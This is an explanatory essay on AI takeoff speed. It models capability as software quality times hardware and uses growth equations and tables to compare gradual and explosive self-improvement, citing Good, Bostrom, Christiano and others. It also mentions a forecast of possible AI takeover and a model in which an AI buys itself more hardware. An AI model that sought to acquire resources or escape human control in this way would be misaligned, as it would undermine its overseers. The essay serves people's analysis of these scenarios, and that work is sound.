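# Soft versus hard takeoff: what follows if AI capability is software quality times hardware

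## What takeoff means and how its speed is described

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some forecasters expect this to take years, with fast but foreseeable progress. Others expect it to take a few weeks, with almost no warning from earlier progress. Much of the disagreement is about how fast a system improves when it also does the work of improving itself.

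The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the question its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, it could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

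Good had already written about the explosion in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), and *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) describes a route to it. He thought that once engineers had a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978, but by 1965 he would say only that the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. A note to the 1962 essay explains that by "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had ever occurred in any science, but it doesn't specify a number of years.

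It also leaves a gap in the argument, because whether there is an explosion depends on how much each round of improvement adds and how long it takes. Suppose each machine designs a better one, but the first successor adds half of the original's ability, the next a quarter, and the next an eighth. Ability keeps rising but never reaches twice its starting level. Or suppose every gain is the same size but takes twice as long as the one before. Good's premise holds in both cases, but there is no explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) uses the term recursive self-improvement for the whole loop, in which one AI builds a second and the second builds a third, and he deliberately includes cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

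### Soft and hard, slow and fast

Takeoff speed is traditionally described as soft or hard. The glossary of LessWrong, a web forum that has hosted much of this debate, describes a soft takeoff as self-improvement over years or decades, and a hard takeoff as an abrupt, local expansion within minutes, days or months. "Local" means that a single AI pulls away from everyone else. The definitions used here leave that condition out, because who gets ahead is a separate matter from how fast ability rises. A takeoff is soft when ability rises along a continuous, foreseeable curve, usually over years or longer. It is hard when ability rises abruptly, over days to months, with little warning from the earlier trend.

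"Soft" and "hard" each describe how long a takeoff lasts, whether capability jumps at some point, and whether growth accelerates, though these properties can vary separately.

Duration is the calendar time from human-level ability to far beyond it. It differs from "timelines", which forecasters use to mean the wait from today until human-level AI arrives. A person can consistently expect a long wait followed by a short takeoff. People also choose different start and end points for takeoff. A commenter under the LessWrong post *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* says that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another.

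A jump is a gain that arrives more or less at once, although the earlier trend would have taken years to produce it. Writers who expect no jump often speak of a continuous takeoff, usually meaning that careful extrapolation from the past would not go badly wrong. The term can mislead readers who take "continuous" in its mathematical sense, because, as Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* points out, one can model even a hard takeoff as a continuous function.

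Growth accelerates when the growth rate rises. The rate can rise very sharply without a jump in the curve, and a curve can jump even if it otherwise grows at a steady rate.

The phrase "slow takeoff" invites confusion between these. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano popularised it for a world in which economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Many readers took it to mean a takeoff that lasts longer. But *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* tentatively argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time, because AI helps to build better AI all the way up, whereas on a sharp path nobody applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end. Another commenter gives an example in which superintelligence needs 10³⁴ computing operations and the first AI able to transform the economy needs 3 × 10³³, about a third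 as many. Both amounts are enormous, so both systems are far off. Yet once developers can afford the smaller amount, they may need only another year of scaling to reach the larger, which would make the takeoff both smooth and short.

Christiano's later forecasts make the old label even more awkward. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), by November 2026 Christiano was predicting very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months.

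### Doubling times

The simplest way to describe acceleration is by how long each successive doubling takes. In every row of the table below, ability first doubles after 12 months, and the rows differ only in what happens after that.

| Kind of growth | Months for the first four doublings | Ability after four years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 5 |
| Exponential | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 16 |
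| Double exponential | 12, 7, 5, 3.9 | about 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | none: the curve reaches infinity at 24 months |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, as money does at a fixed rate of interest. In double exponential growth, the exponent grows exponentially. The table's example starts at 2 and squares every year, which gives 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Its doubling times keep shrinking, but more and more slowly, and their sum has no limit, so ability keeps growing but is finite at any given time.

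Hyperbolic growth is different in kind because infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In the table, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so all of them together take 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months.

Economists usually describe most of these cases with one equation, $dA/dt = kA^p$, where *A* is ability, *k* is a constant and the exponent *p* sets how strongly current ability affects further growth. Growth is linear when *p* = 0 and exponential when *p* = 1. Values between 0 and 1 give growth that is faster than linear but slower than exponential. Any *p* above 1 gives hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling is shorter than the last by a factor of $2^{p-1}$. The table's example has *p* = 2. Double exponential growth follows a slightly different equation, $dA/dt = A\log A$, so models that use only a power of *A* leave it out and, as Ord complains, treat everything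 faster than an exponential as if it must reach infinity.

The difference is hard to see early on. A hyperbola with *p* = 1.5 has doubling times of 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months and reaches infinity after about 41 months. Over those four doublings it is behind the double exponential in the table, which never reaches infinity. Ord makes a similar point with monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30%. That looks like the start of a hyperbola, but if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the curve never becomes infinite. Shrinking doubling times are therefore good evidence that growth is accelerating, but poor evidence of whether it will become infinite at a finite date.

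Ord takes a simple hyperbolic takeoff from a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. In the model, computing speed is doubling every two years when AI running on those computers takes over the work of improving them. After one doubling the AI researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after it half a year, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. The model is useful mostly because its assumptions are easy to see. But chip progress has required ever more labour and capital, and a factory for a new generation of chips takes time to build however quickly its designers think.

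### What infinity on paper means

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation describes a feedback but leaves out whatever would eventually weaken it. Exponential models have the same defect. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until food runs short, then growth slows and the curve becomes S-shaped, but the exponential is still useful for describing the first few hours. If an equation's curve becomes infinite at some date, something missing from the equation must weaken the feedback before then.

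Even if ability can't become infinite, the model can still be roughly right about when it becomes very large, provided that the feedback holds that far. On the hyperbola in the table, ability reaches 24 times its starting level after 23 months. If a hard limit stops all progress at a thousand times the starting level, the curve reaches that limit about eighteen hours before the two years are up. If the limit is a million times the starting level, the curve reaches it about a minute before.

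That proviso is a large one, because on the same curve, going from 500 to 1,000 times the starting level takes less than a day, and somebody or something has to find an improvement, build it and put it to use in that time. A doubling time doesn't directly measure how long one such round takes. As Ord points out, a loop that doubles ability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds.

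An infinity can also result from the choice of scale. If a machine becomes perfectly reliable at a task, its average time between failures becomes infinite, while its rate of correct answers reaches 100%. This doesn't require anything impossible, and the machine may still be hopeless at everything else.

### Software quality and hardware

Even when growth stays finite, its description can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But a fixed gain in Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Ord finds it unclear which description is better. Whether a curve reaches infinity at a finite date depends less on the scale, because if a quantity outgrows every bound by some date, so does its logarithm. Intelligence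 in general is harder to measure than chess skill because researchers do not agree on what to measure. Without a unit, asking whether "intelligence" will double in six months has little meaning.

Modellers get around this by measuring how much computing power a given piece of mental work requires. Software quality is the amount of useful cognitive work an AI system gets from a unit of hardware, and hardware here means the computing power available to run AI systems on research. Suppose an AI system needs 1,000 chips for a day to search a large program for errors. Engineers then improve the system so that it finds the same errors, equally reliably, in a day on 500 chips. Its software quality has doubled. If the laboratory keeps all 1,000 chips running, it can now search two such programs a day, as it could have with the old software and 2,000 chips. Tripling software quality and doubling the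 hardware gives six times the work. Ord states the same relation as AI labour equals compute times efficiency.

On this scale, a doubling has a definite meaning at every level, as an equation for software progress requires. The two factors also differ in practice, because a laboratory can copy better software onto every chip it owns as soon as the software exists, while more hardware has to come from a factory.

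The product measures a quantity of work, though. Two copies of a competent researcher do not add up to one brilliant researcher, and Ord suggests that "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name for what these models describe. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since an AI that can make itself cheaper to run could also look for ways to make itself smarter. But he also doubts that unlimited computing power would let current kinds of systems excel at tasks that nobody has a clean way to score, so rapid growth in the quantity of work need not bring superhuman ability at everything.

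The three main positions on takeoff differ over how this quantity will grow once AI does most of the research. Defenders of a gradual takeoff, among them the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expect diminishing returns to offset most of what AI adds to research, so ability rises over years without an explosion. Those who expect a sudden takeoff, a view that owes most to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think an AI able to take over its own improvement could go from about human level to far beyond it within months or even days. On the intermediate view, which Christiano did most to develop, ability grows without a jump, but each doubling takes less time than the last, and AI changes the world in obvious ways before growth is fastest.

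## Intelligence as software quality times hardware: the model and its equation

Much of the disagreement between these positions fits into one small model, which writes an AI's intelligence as a product:

$$I = S \times H$$

In the equation *I* = *S* × *H*, *S* is software quality and *H* is hardware, so *I* is how much useful cognitive work the AI does in a given time. *Why AI may not foom*, a LessWrong post published by May 2013, uses the same product with different letters. Its author told a commenter that "intelligence" in the post meant the ability to do AI research and to program AIs, which is the only kind of work the feedback requires.

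Doubling either factor in a product has the same effect, as in the example of the 1,000 chips. Neither factor has a threshold, so halving the hardware halves the work whether the laboratory goes from a million chips to 500,000 or from two chips to one. Real systems depart from this rule when hardware is very limited, because a model too large for a computer's memory may not run on it at all.

*Why AI may not foom* briefly defends multiplying software quality by hardware. Hardware that runs twice as fast should find upgrades twice as fast, and twice as much hardware should do the same if the AI can split up the search for upgrades perfectly. A commenter objected that performance rarely rises in proportion to hardware, and the author answered that doubled hardware would still solve the same problem in half the time. One reply was that speeding up a chicken's brain 10,000 times would not make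 it superhuman. Another cited the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. In the worst case, doubling the hardware lets a program handle 1,001 cities in the time it used to take for 1,000.

Both sides are right, because the product measures only the quantity of work, not how hard a problem the AI can solve. So the model is most reliable where research consists of many tasks the AI can already do.

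### The simplest equation

To turn the product into a forecast, one needs a rule for how research improves the software. The simplest rule makes progress proportional to research effort *E*:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = kE$$

The constant *k* is how much software quality one unit of effort adds in a year. The result depends on where the effort comes from.

If a fixed number of people do the research, *E* is a constant *R* and software quality grows linearly, as $S = S_0 + kRt$. If it starts at 1 and the researchers add 0.2 a year, it reaches 2 after five years and 4 after another ten.

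If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, its effort is *S* × *H*, and the equation becomes $dS/dt = kHS$. The solution is $S = S_0e^{kHt}$, which is exponential growth at a rate *g* of *kH*. If *kH* is 0.2 a year, software quality doubles every 3.5 years. The doubling time stays constant even though the AI feeds its improvements back into its own research, because software that is twice as good produces improvements twice as fast but needs twice as large an improvement to double again. If the laboratory doubles its hardware, the doubling time falls to 1.7 years and stays there.

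Growing hardware changes this. If *H* grows at a steady rate *h* from a starting level $H_0$, the growth rate of software also rises at the rate *h*, and the solution is a double exponential:

$$S = S_0 \exp\left[\frac{kH_0}{h}\left(e^{ht}-1\right)\right]$$

Suppose that the chips double every year and that software initially improves at 20% a year, the same starting rate as for the AI on fixed hardware and the human team. The rate rises to 40% a year after one year and 80% after two. After five years, the software's quality is about 7,700 times its starting level, compared with 2.7 times for the AI on fixed hardware and twice for the human team.

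The futurist Ray Kurzweil also favoured double exponential growth, as Ord notes, but he derived it from a feedback loop in which each researcher becomes slightly more productive as the number of researchers grows. In the model here, the extra acceleration comes from an outside supply of chips and lasts only as long as that supply keeps growing exponentially.

### Diminishing returns

The simplest equation assumes that a unit of effort always adds the same amount of quality, and that twice the effort adds twice as much. The general form relaxes both assumptions:

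$$\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,S^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Dividing both sides by *S* gives the growth rate, $g = kE^{\lambda}/S^{\beta}$. The growth rate rises with effort and falls with past progress, and the exponents lambda (λ) and beta (β) set how strong each effect is. In the simplest equation, both exponents are 1.

Lambda is usually below 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this stepping on toes. If lambda is 0.5, a lab needs four times the staff to go twice as fast. A commenter under *Why AI may not foom* guessed that one smart person with 100 days would beat 100 smart people with one day on most tasks, and probably even 1,000. Taken literally, the guess about 1,000 people implies a lambda below two-thirds, since 1,000 to the power of two-thirds is 100.

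Beta measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better, an effect that economists call fishing out. With constant effort, each doubling takes $2^{\beta}$ times as long as the one before. That means it takes the same time if beta is 0, twice as long if beta is 1, as on the straight line above, and four times as long if beta is 2. One might expect a positive beta because researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, and because a complex program has many parts. In an example from the post, a programmer who spends 5% of the time looking through code gains only about 5% from a tool that makes the search instantaneous, so large gains require improvements to nearly everything.

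The ratio of the two exponents, *r* = λ/β, measures the returns to software research. It is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, if the extra effort comes from more researchers working in parallel. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to sort the outcomes of fully automated research. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, keeps its pace if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* is above 1.

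Their sorting follows from the equation in one step. While people still do some of the research, *E* is the sum of their effort and the AI's. Once AI does all of it, *E* is *S* × *H*, and

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = kH^{\lambda}S^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

On fixed hardware, this is again the power equation $dA/dt = kA^p$, with $p = 1 + λ − β$. Growth is slower than exponential if λ is less than β, exponential if they are equal, and hyperbolic if λ is greater. In the table, λ is 0.6, and software quality starts at 1 and is growing at 20% a year when AI takes over.

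| Beta | *r* | *S* after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years | If hardware grows exponentially instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 8.5 | settles into an exponential |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 | double exponential |
| 0.3 | 2 | 3.3 | 21 | about 2,150 | hyperbolic, with an earlier infinity |

The curve in the last row reaches infinity after 16.7 years. In general, the time to infinity is 1/((λ − β)*g*) years, where *g* is the growth rate at the moment of takeover. But the three rows look similar for the first few years. The first doubling takes 3.9, 3.5 or 3.1 years, a difference that could easily be missed when measuring software quality.

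The top row is the best case for a gradual takeoff, and growing hardware makes it more interesting. Hardware growth raises *g* by a proportion λ*h* each year, while the growing difficulty of the research lowers it by (β − λ)*g*. These effects cancel when

$$g = \frac{\lambda h}{\beta-\lambda}$$

Whether *g* starts above or below this level, it moves towards it. With hardware growing at 30% a year and the exponents of the top row, software growth settles at 60% a year. This final rate doesn't depend on the constant *k*, so more productive researchers don't change it. A one-off increase in hardware doesn't change it either. If the laboratory suddenly doubles its hardware, software improves about 1.5 times as fast at first, but the growth rate then drifts back, leaving software quality four times as high as it would otherwise have been.

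The settled rate can be very high, though. Lowering β from 0.9 to 0.7 raises it from 60% to 180% a year, and at β = 0.61 it is 1,800%. So a λ below β rules out an explosion on fixed hardware, but doesn't by itself keep progress slow. It does limit how abruptly the pace can change. The growth rate can itself grow no faster than λ*h*, here 18% a year, so going from 20% to 121% takes at least ten years, and an observer tracking the trend would see the rise coming.

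### Why a smooth exponential needs an argument

Software progress that has been exponential under human researchers may not stay exponential once AI takes over their work, as the general equation shows.

If a fixed number of researchers keeps doubling the quality of its software every two years, the growth rate $kR^{\lambda}/S^{\beta}$ stays constant while *S* rises, which is possible only if beta is 0. When AI effort, $HS$, replaces $R$, the equation becomes $dS/dt = kH^{\lambda}S^{1+\lambda}$, which is hyperbolic for any positive lambda. Software quality reaches infinity 2.9 years after the handover if lambda is 1, and after 5.8 years if researchers get in each other's way so much that lambda is only 0.5.

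*Takeoff speed* makes this mistake in an example. An AI starts on January 1 by making forty breakthroughs a year, and each one makes it 10% faster. The first breakthrough comes around January 10, the next on January 18, and by the beginning of March there is one about every three days. The passage calls this feedback "exponential" and, in the same sentence, says it approaches an asymptote, but an exponential has no vertical asymptote. The intervals shrink by a constant factor, so they add up to a finite total of about 100 days, and infinitely many breakthroughs would have to happen before mid-April. If the rate stayed at forty breakthroughs a year, the growth would be exponential, and the AI would be about 45 times as fast after a year. The growth here is hyperbolic because each breakthrough also makes the next one come sooner.

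Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* has a version of the same result, which Ben Hoffman sets out in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*. A system improves at a rate equal to the work applied to it, which Bostrom calls optimisation power, divided by its recalcitrance, the work that the next unit of intelligence requires. If recalcitrance is constant, a system working on itself grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the system improves by the same amount every year. But if a team working at a constant rate has been doubling the system's intelligence at regular intervals, recalcitrance must have been falling as intelligence rose, and growth becomes hyperbolic when the system takes over from the team.

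Research teams have rarely stayed the same size. When human effort grows at a rate *n*, the general equation settles at a growth rate of λ*n*/β, so software quality can grow exponentially even when beta is large. Imagine two industries whose software has improved by 30% a year for decades. One has a constant number of researchers, so its beta is 0. In the other, effort has grown at 60% a year, with a lambda of 0.6 and a beta of 1.2. If AI takes over all the research while hardware stays fixed, software quality grows hyperbolically in the first industry and slower than exponentially in the second. Choosing between these forecasts therefore requires data on past research effort as well as software quality.

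Hoffman makes this point about Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Bostrom uses it as an example of increasing returns, though he acknowledges that the industry seems to have put ever more resources into it. Hoffman prefers an older regularity, Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production rises. If production grows exponentially, costs fall exponentially, even if no research team stays at a constant size. He cites a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues that found that in a variety of industries with exponentially falling costs, production took less time to double than costs took to halve. This evidence is about manufacturing, so it can't settle the value of beta for AI software, but it shows how easily growing inputs can look like constant returns.

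The same confusion came up in a comment on *Why AI may not foom*. The commenter took an AI that improves itself by 1.25% in its first year and assumed that, because it was becoming more capable, it would improve by 2.5% the next year and 6% the year after, doubling within five years. The author asked why the rate wouldn't stay at 1.25% of an increasingly large number, which gives a doubling time of more than fifty years. The commenter admitted to having put it badly and gave a better reason. Solving the first problems may make later ones easier, which would mean a low beta. The author replied that diminishing returns have the opposite effect and that neither effect is obviously stronger.

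*Why AI may not foom* sorts possible improvements into tiers, each of which doubles software quality. If every tier takes twice as much intellectual labour as the one before, an AI that is twice as good gets through it in the same time, so software quality grows exponentially even on fixed hardware. Growth is slower than exponential if the labour more than doubles from one tier to the next, and faster if it less than doubles. The post gives no strong reason why the labour should exactly double. It takes its exponential growth from the philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, and the author admits to favouring the equation because it is obvious.

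Economists call the case where lambda equals beta a knife edge, because the slightest difference between the two makes growth faster or slower than exponential. Exponential growth is more robust when hardware grows at a constant rate and lambda is below beta, since it then holds for a whole range of exponents. The past trend alone isn't enough to support smooth exponential progress, so its defenders need to argue for that combination or explain why the two exponents should be equal.

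### Where the equation comes from

The general form comes from the economics of long-run growth. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain how technology advances, using the stock of ideas instead of software quality and human researchers instead of *E*. His version assumes diminishing returns, so a constant population can't keep technology growing exponentially. According to Ord, Jones suggested that technology had allowed the population to grow exponentially, which in turn made technology grow exponentially. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer had already modelled how population and technology increased each other over the last million years, and his equations gave hyperbolic growth.

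When researchers are human, better technology leads to more researchers through births, which takes a generation. An AI laboratory can complete this loop as fast as it can install new software, because the labour available to it is *S* × *H*. Substituting this product into Jones's equation makes a hyperbola possible even in a model with diminishing returns. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether this feedback is strong enough to overcome those returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, derive their simulation from the same growth model.

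Computer scientists had made the substitution much earlier. Ord credits it to Solomonoff's model of 1985 and to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who published his versions in 1999 and 2003. In their equations AI labour speeds up Moore's law, so the quantity that improves is chip speed. Moravec found that infinitely many rounds of research can fit into a finite time even if the improvement is slower than exponential. If the machines of the *n*th generation are *n*² times as fast as the first, successive rounds take 1, ¼, ⅑ and ¹⁄₁₆ as long as the first round, and infinitely many of them take about 1.64 times as long. If the machines are only *n* times as fast, the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ as long, and the total time grows without limit.

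Solomonoff and Moravec also expected hardware to bring about the first human-level AI. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg's account of a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, calls this the "hardware argument": Moore's law produces cheap processors with the power of a human brain by, for example, 2040, human-level AI follows within thirty years, and that leads to an intelligence explosion. Sandberg and Shulman asked what would happen if software were the limiting factor. In the model, either hardware or software can be the limiting factor, because the same *I* can come from modest software on a lot of hardware or excellent software on very little.

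Hoffman's model also has two factors, but the AI chooses how to divide its time between improving its own algorithms and earning money to buy hardware. He first defines intelligence as the logarithm of software times hardware, so doubling either one adds a fixed amount. He then generalises to a product in which each factor has its own exponent, which is the Cobb-Douglas function economists use for output from labour and capital. Intelligence grows exponentially if the two exponents add up to 1, reaches infinity in finite time if they add up to more, and grows as a power of time if they add up to less.

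In the plain product *S* × *H*, each exponent is 1, so they add up to 2 and Hoffman's model reaches infinity in finite time. The simplest software equation gave only exponential growth because its hardware was fixed, whereas Hoffman's AI spends its earnings on more chips. Its best plan is to spend half its effort on software and half on earning money, whatever the hardware costs, as long as the price stays fixed. *Why AI may not foom* finds the same split for "maximum explosivity", but suggests that careful planning could stop an AI that is not yet superintelligent from getting more hardware. A constant price is also a generous assumption when the AI's demand for chips is heading towards infinity. Still, the comparison shows that the effect of hardware growth depends on its source. Chips that arrive at a rate set by outside factories can turn slower-than-exponential growth into exponential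 growth, while chips that the AI buys with its own work add a second feedback loop.

### The objection to schematic equations

A commenter under *Why AI may not foom* called its use of schematic differential equations "horrifically bad" and said that even a naive check of the units would show they are meaningless. The author replied that equations are fine as long as nobody gives them more weight than words, and that thinking with an explicit model is usually more useful than reasoning by analogy or association.

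The complaint about units can be answered more directly by measuring software quality and effort as multiples of their starting levels, *s* and *e*. The general equation then becomes $ds/dt = g_0 s^{1-\beta}e^{\lambda}$, where $g_0$ is the initial growth rate, and the only unit left is time. A subtler worry is that beta depends on the scale for software quality. If one person reports the square of another's figure, their values of beta differ by a factor of two. But the model restricts the choice of scale, because *S* times hardware must equal the AI's research effort. Someone who uses the square must take its root before calculating effort, which also halves the exponent that lambda contributes. Whether lambda exceeds beta is therefore the same on both scales.

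Yudkowsky's doubts in *Hard Takeoff* are harder to answer. He didn't believe any mathematics could quantitatively predict the path of a hard takeoff, because real research has jumps, bottlenecks, windfalls and insights, and a system that works on itself will amplify even small irregularities. A commenter replied that this was a reason to say "I don't know what will happen", and that it undercut Yudkowsky's own claim that returns are unlikely to diminish at exactly the right rate for a soft takeoff. Yudkowsky answered that these are different tasks, since someone who can't predict an asteroid's exact path may still be able to estimate how small a region of space it must pass through to hit the Earth.

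The equation supports only part of Yudkowsky's argument. Suppose the software in each of the table's three cases starts out 10% better. When lambda exceeds beta, the lead grows, and after fifteen years the software is three times as good as it would have been without the head start. When the exponents are equal, the lead stays at 10%. When lambda is below beta, it shrinks to about 5%. So recursion amplifies small irregularities only if returns are already high enough for an explosion, and with lower returns it smooths them out. The region that allows a soft takeoff is also much larger than Yudkowsky's "keyhole" once hardware growth comes from outside the system, since any lambda below beta allows one. The equation treats the exponents as constants, so it can't model a discovery large enough to change them.

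Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion, but caution that this conclusion relies on limited data and stylised modelling assumptions. One of these assumptions is that diminishing returns never stop progress completely. In the general equation, software quality keeps rising as long as anybody works on it, however large beta is. A commenter under *Why AI may not foom* pointed out that for any given task and hardware there is a most efficient program, and that a program with 25% of that efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. Davidson and Houlden's simulation therefore has a separate parameter for how far software is from its effective limits. The general equation can still be a good approximation until software gets near those limits, but it can't be used to work out how many doublings are left.

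## Why an AI equal to the whole research community need not speed progress up

The general equation treats research effort the same whether it comes from people or machines, and the strongest argument for a gradual takeoff starts from that premise. *Why AI may not foom* argues that an AI as good at AI research as all the world's AI researchers combined will produce new insights at the same rate they do. Those researchers haven't produced extremely fast progress, so an AI that equals them shouldn't either.

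At parity, the AI's effort *S* × *H* equals the human effort *R*, so total effort is twice *R* if people keep working. Total effort rises to that level gradually, because earlier AIs supplied a tenth and then half as much effort as the human community, bringing the total to 1.1 and then 1.5 times *R*. If lambda is below 1, research speeds up by less than the increase in effort. At a lambda of 0.6, doubling the effort makes research only about 1.5 times as fast.

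In the post's example, the field begins in 2000 and AI reaches parity in 2080. The software then embodies eighty years of the community's work, and the AI adds another year's worth each year. That is growth of about 1.25% a year, with a doubling time of around 58 years according to the post. This growth is exponential, but so is the growth of a savings account at 1% interest, which never makes its owner suddenly rich, as a blog post from Princeton CITP points out.

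The example depends more on its assumptions than the argument does. It leaves out the human researchers after 2080, and if they carry on, the software doubles in 32 years. It also assumes that the community stayed the same size for eighty years. If its effort had grown by 5% a year instead, all its past work would equal about twenty years at the final rate, and the AI alone would double the software in fourteen years. It still holds that progress at parity continues at roughly the pace people had set, whatever that pace was.

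The post cites compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, as evidence that software progress is slow. About thirty years of compiler research up to 2001 made typical programs run 3.3 times as fast if they worked mostly with whole numbers (one doubling every 18 years), and 8.1 times as fast if they worked mostly with decimals (one doubling every 10 years). But a commenter objected that these figures come from recompiling old programs. Modern programs for the same scientific problems often run about a thousand times as fast because they use better algorithms, and an AI could change its algorithms too.

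### Growth that slows down at parity

The simplest equation with both kinds of researcher is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = k(R + SH)$$

In the table, *k* is 0.1, and human effort and hardware both stay at 1, so parity comes when *S* = 1.

| Software quality | Total effort | Quality gained per year | Growth rate | Growth rate with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 110% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 30% | 20% |
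| 1 (parity) | 2 | 0.2 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 15% | 5% |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 | 11% | 1% |

By the last row of the table, the AI's help makes software improve eleven times as fast as it would with people alone. Yet the growth rate falls throughout, including at parity. Part of the effort comes from a fixed number of people, so total effort grows more slowly than software quality. The last doubling before parity takes 2.9 years, the next takes 4.1 and the one after that 5.1. The doubling time keeps lengthening towards 6.9 years.

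### When mixed effort accelerates

This example has a lambda and a beta of 1, and neither the hardware nor the number of people grows. The general equation gives a rule for other cases. Since $g = kE^{\lambda}/S^{\beta}$, the growth rate rises when $E^{\lambda}$ grows faster than $S^{\beta}$. Human effort grows at the rate *n*. AI effort is *S* × *H*, so it grows at *g* + *h*. If AI supplies a share *a* of the total, growth speeds up only if

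$$\lambda\left[a(g+h) + (1-a)n\right] > \beta g$$

The left side is how much growing effort speeds progress up, and the right side is how much harder problems slow it down. When hardware and the number of people are both fixed, the condition simplifies to *a* > β/λ, so AI's share of the effort must exceed 1/*r*. If *r* is 2, acceleration begins when AI supplies half the effort, which is parity with the human researchers. If *r* is 1.25, it begins at 80%, and if *r* is 1 or less, it never begins.

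The results are different when inputs grow. In the next table, lambda is 1, and hardware and human effort both grow at 40% a year. The first column of growth rates shows the rate at which software progress settles while people do nearly all the research, and the last shows the rate once AI does.

| Beta | People only | At parity | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 1.25 | 32% | 43% | 160% |
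| 1 | 40% | 55% | never settles |

In the first row, the software's doubling time falls from 3.5 years to 1.7 and stays there, as a defender of the gradual view would hope. In the second row, growth ends up five times as fast as before, and with a beta of 1 it keeps accelerating as long as the hardware keeps growing.

At parity, however, these futures look similar. Growth is about a quarter faster than before in the first row and a third faster in the second, and most of the acceleration is still to come. So the parity argument is right that little need change when AI equals the research community, but that is weak evidence about what happens once AI far surpasses it.

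### How long the handover takes

As *SH*/*R*, the ratio of AI effort to human effort, rises, the AI's share of the total effort follows an S-curve, so the model has no date on which AI takes over. For the share to go from 1% to 99%, the ratio has to grow 9,801-fold, from 1/99 to 99. That is about 9.2 e-folds (an e-fold is growth by a factor of 2.72), or a little over thirteen doublings.

The ratio grows at the rate *g* + *h* − *n*, which determines how many years the handover takes. If software improves by 20% a year while hardware and human effort grow equally fast, it takes 46 years. The takeoff model published by Coefficient Giving, which also multiplies software by computing power, uses a tenfold software gain over five years as an illustration. At that pace, with hardware and human effort still growing equally fast, the handover takes 20 years.

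Language models have recently improved much faster. Suppose that software efficiency triples every year, hardware quadruples and the research workforce doubles, which is roughly the pace of the mid-2020s. The ratio of AI to human research effort then grows sixfold a year, and AI goes from 1% of the total effort to 99% in about five years. It goes from matching a tenth of the research community to matching all of it in fifteen months, compared with eleven and a half years at the slow rate.

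These conversions assume constant rates and are not forecasts. In the three rows of the last table, where software speeds up along the way, the handover takes about 36, 20 and 15 years. But the conversions show that a smooth handover can be short or long. Every curve here is continuous, and a laboratory that tracked the ratio could see the handover coming, but at recent rates it would have only a few years to prepare.

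The inputs may also jump before AI reaches parity. In a comment under Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, the AI and nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall predicted that AI would visibly start to work long before any AI could improve itself explosively, and that this would attract money and talent, with better results attracting more money. His precedent was aviation, which received almost no funding before 1910 but had scheduled international flights by the end of the 1920s. In the model, such a boom raises *n* and *h*, so progress accelerates while people still do most of the research. It also reduces the effect of parity, because the human community that AI has to match is growing too.

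### Why self-improvement is not a threshold

Hard-takeoff arguments often assume that progress follows different rules once AI starts to design itself. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), gives the usual version, in which progress goes from linear to exponential when AI takes over the work.

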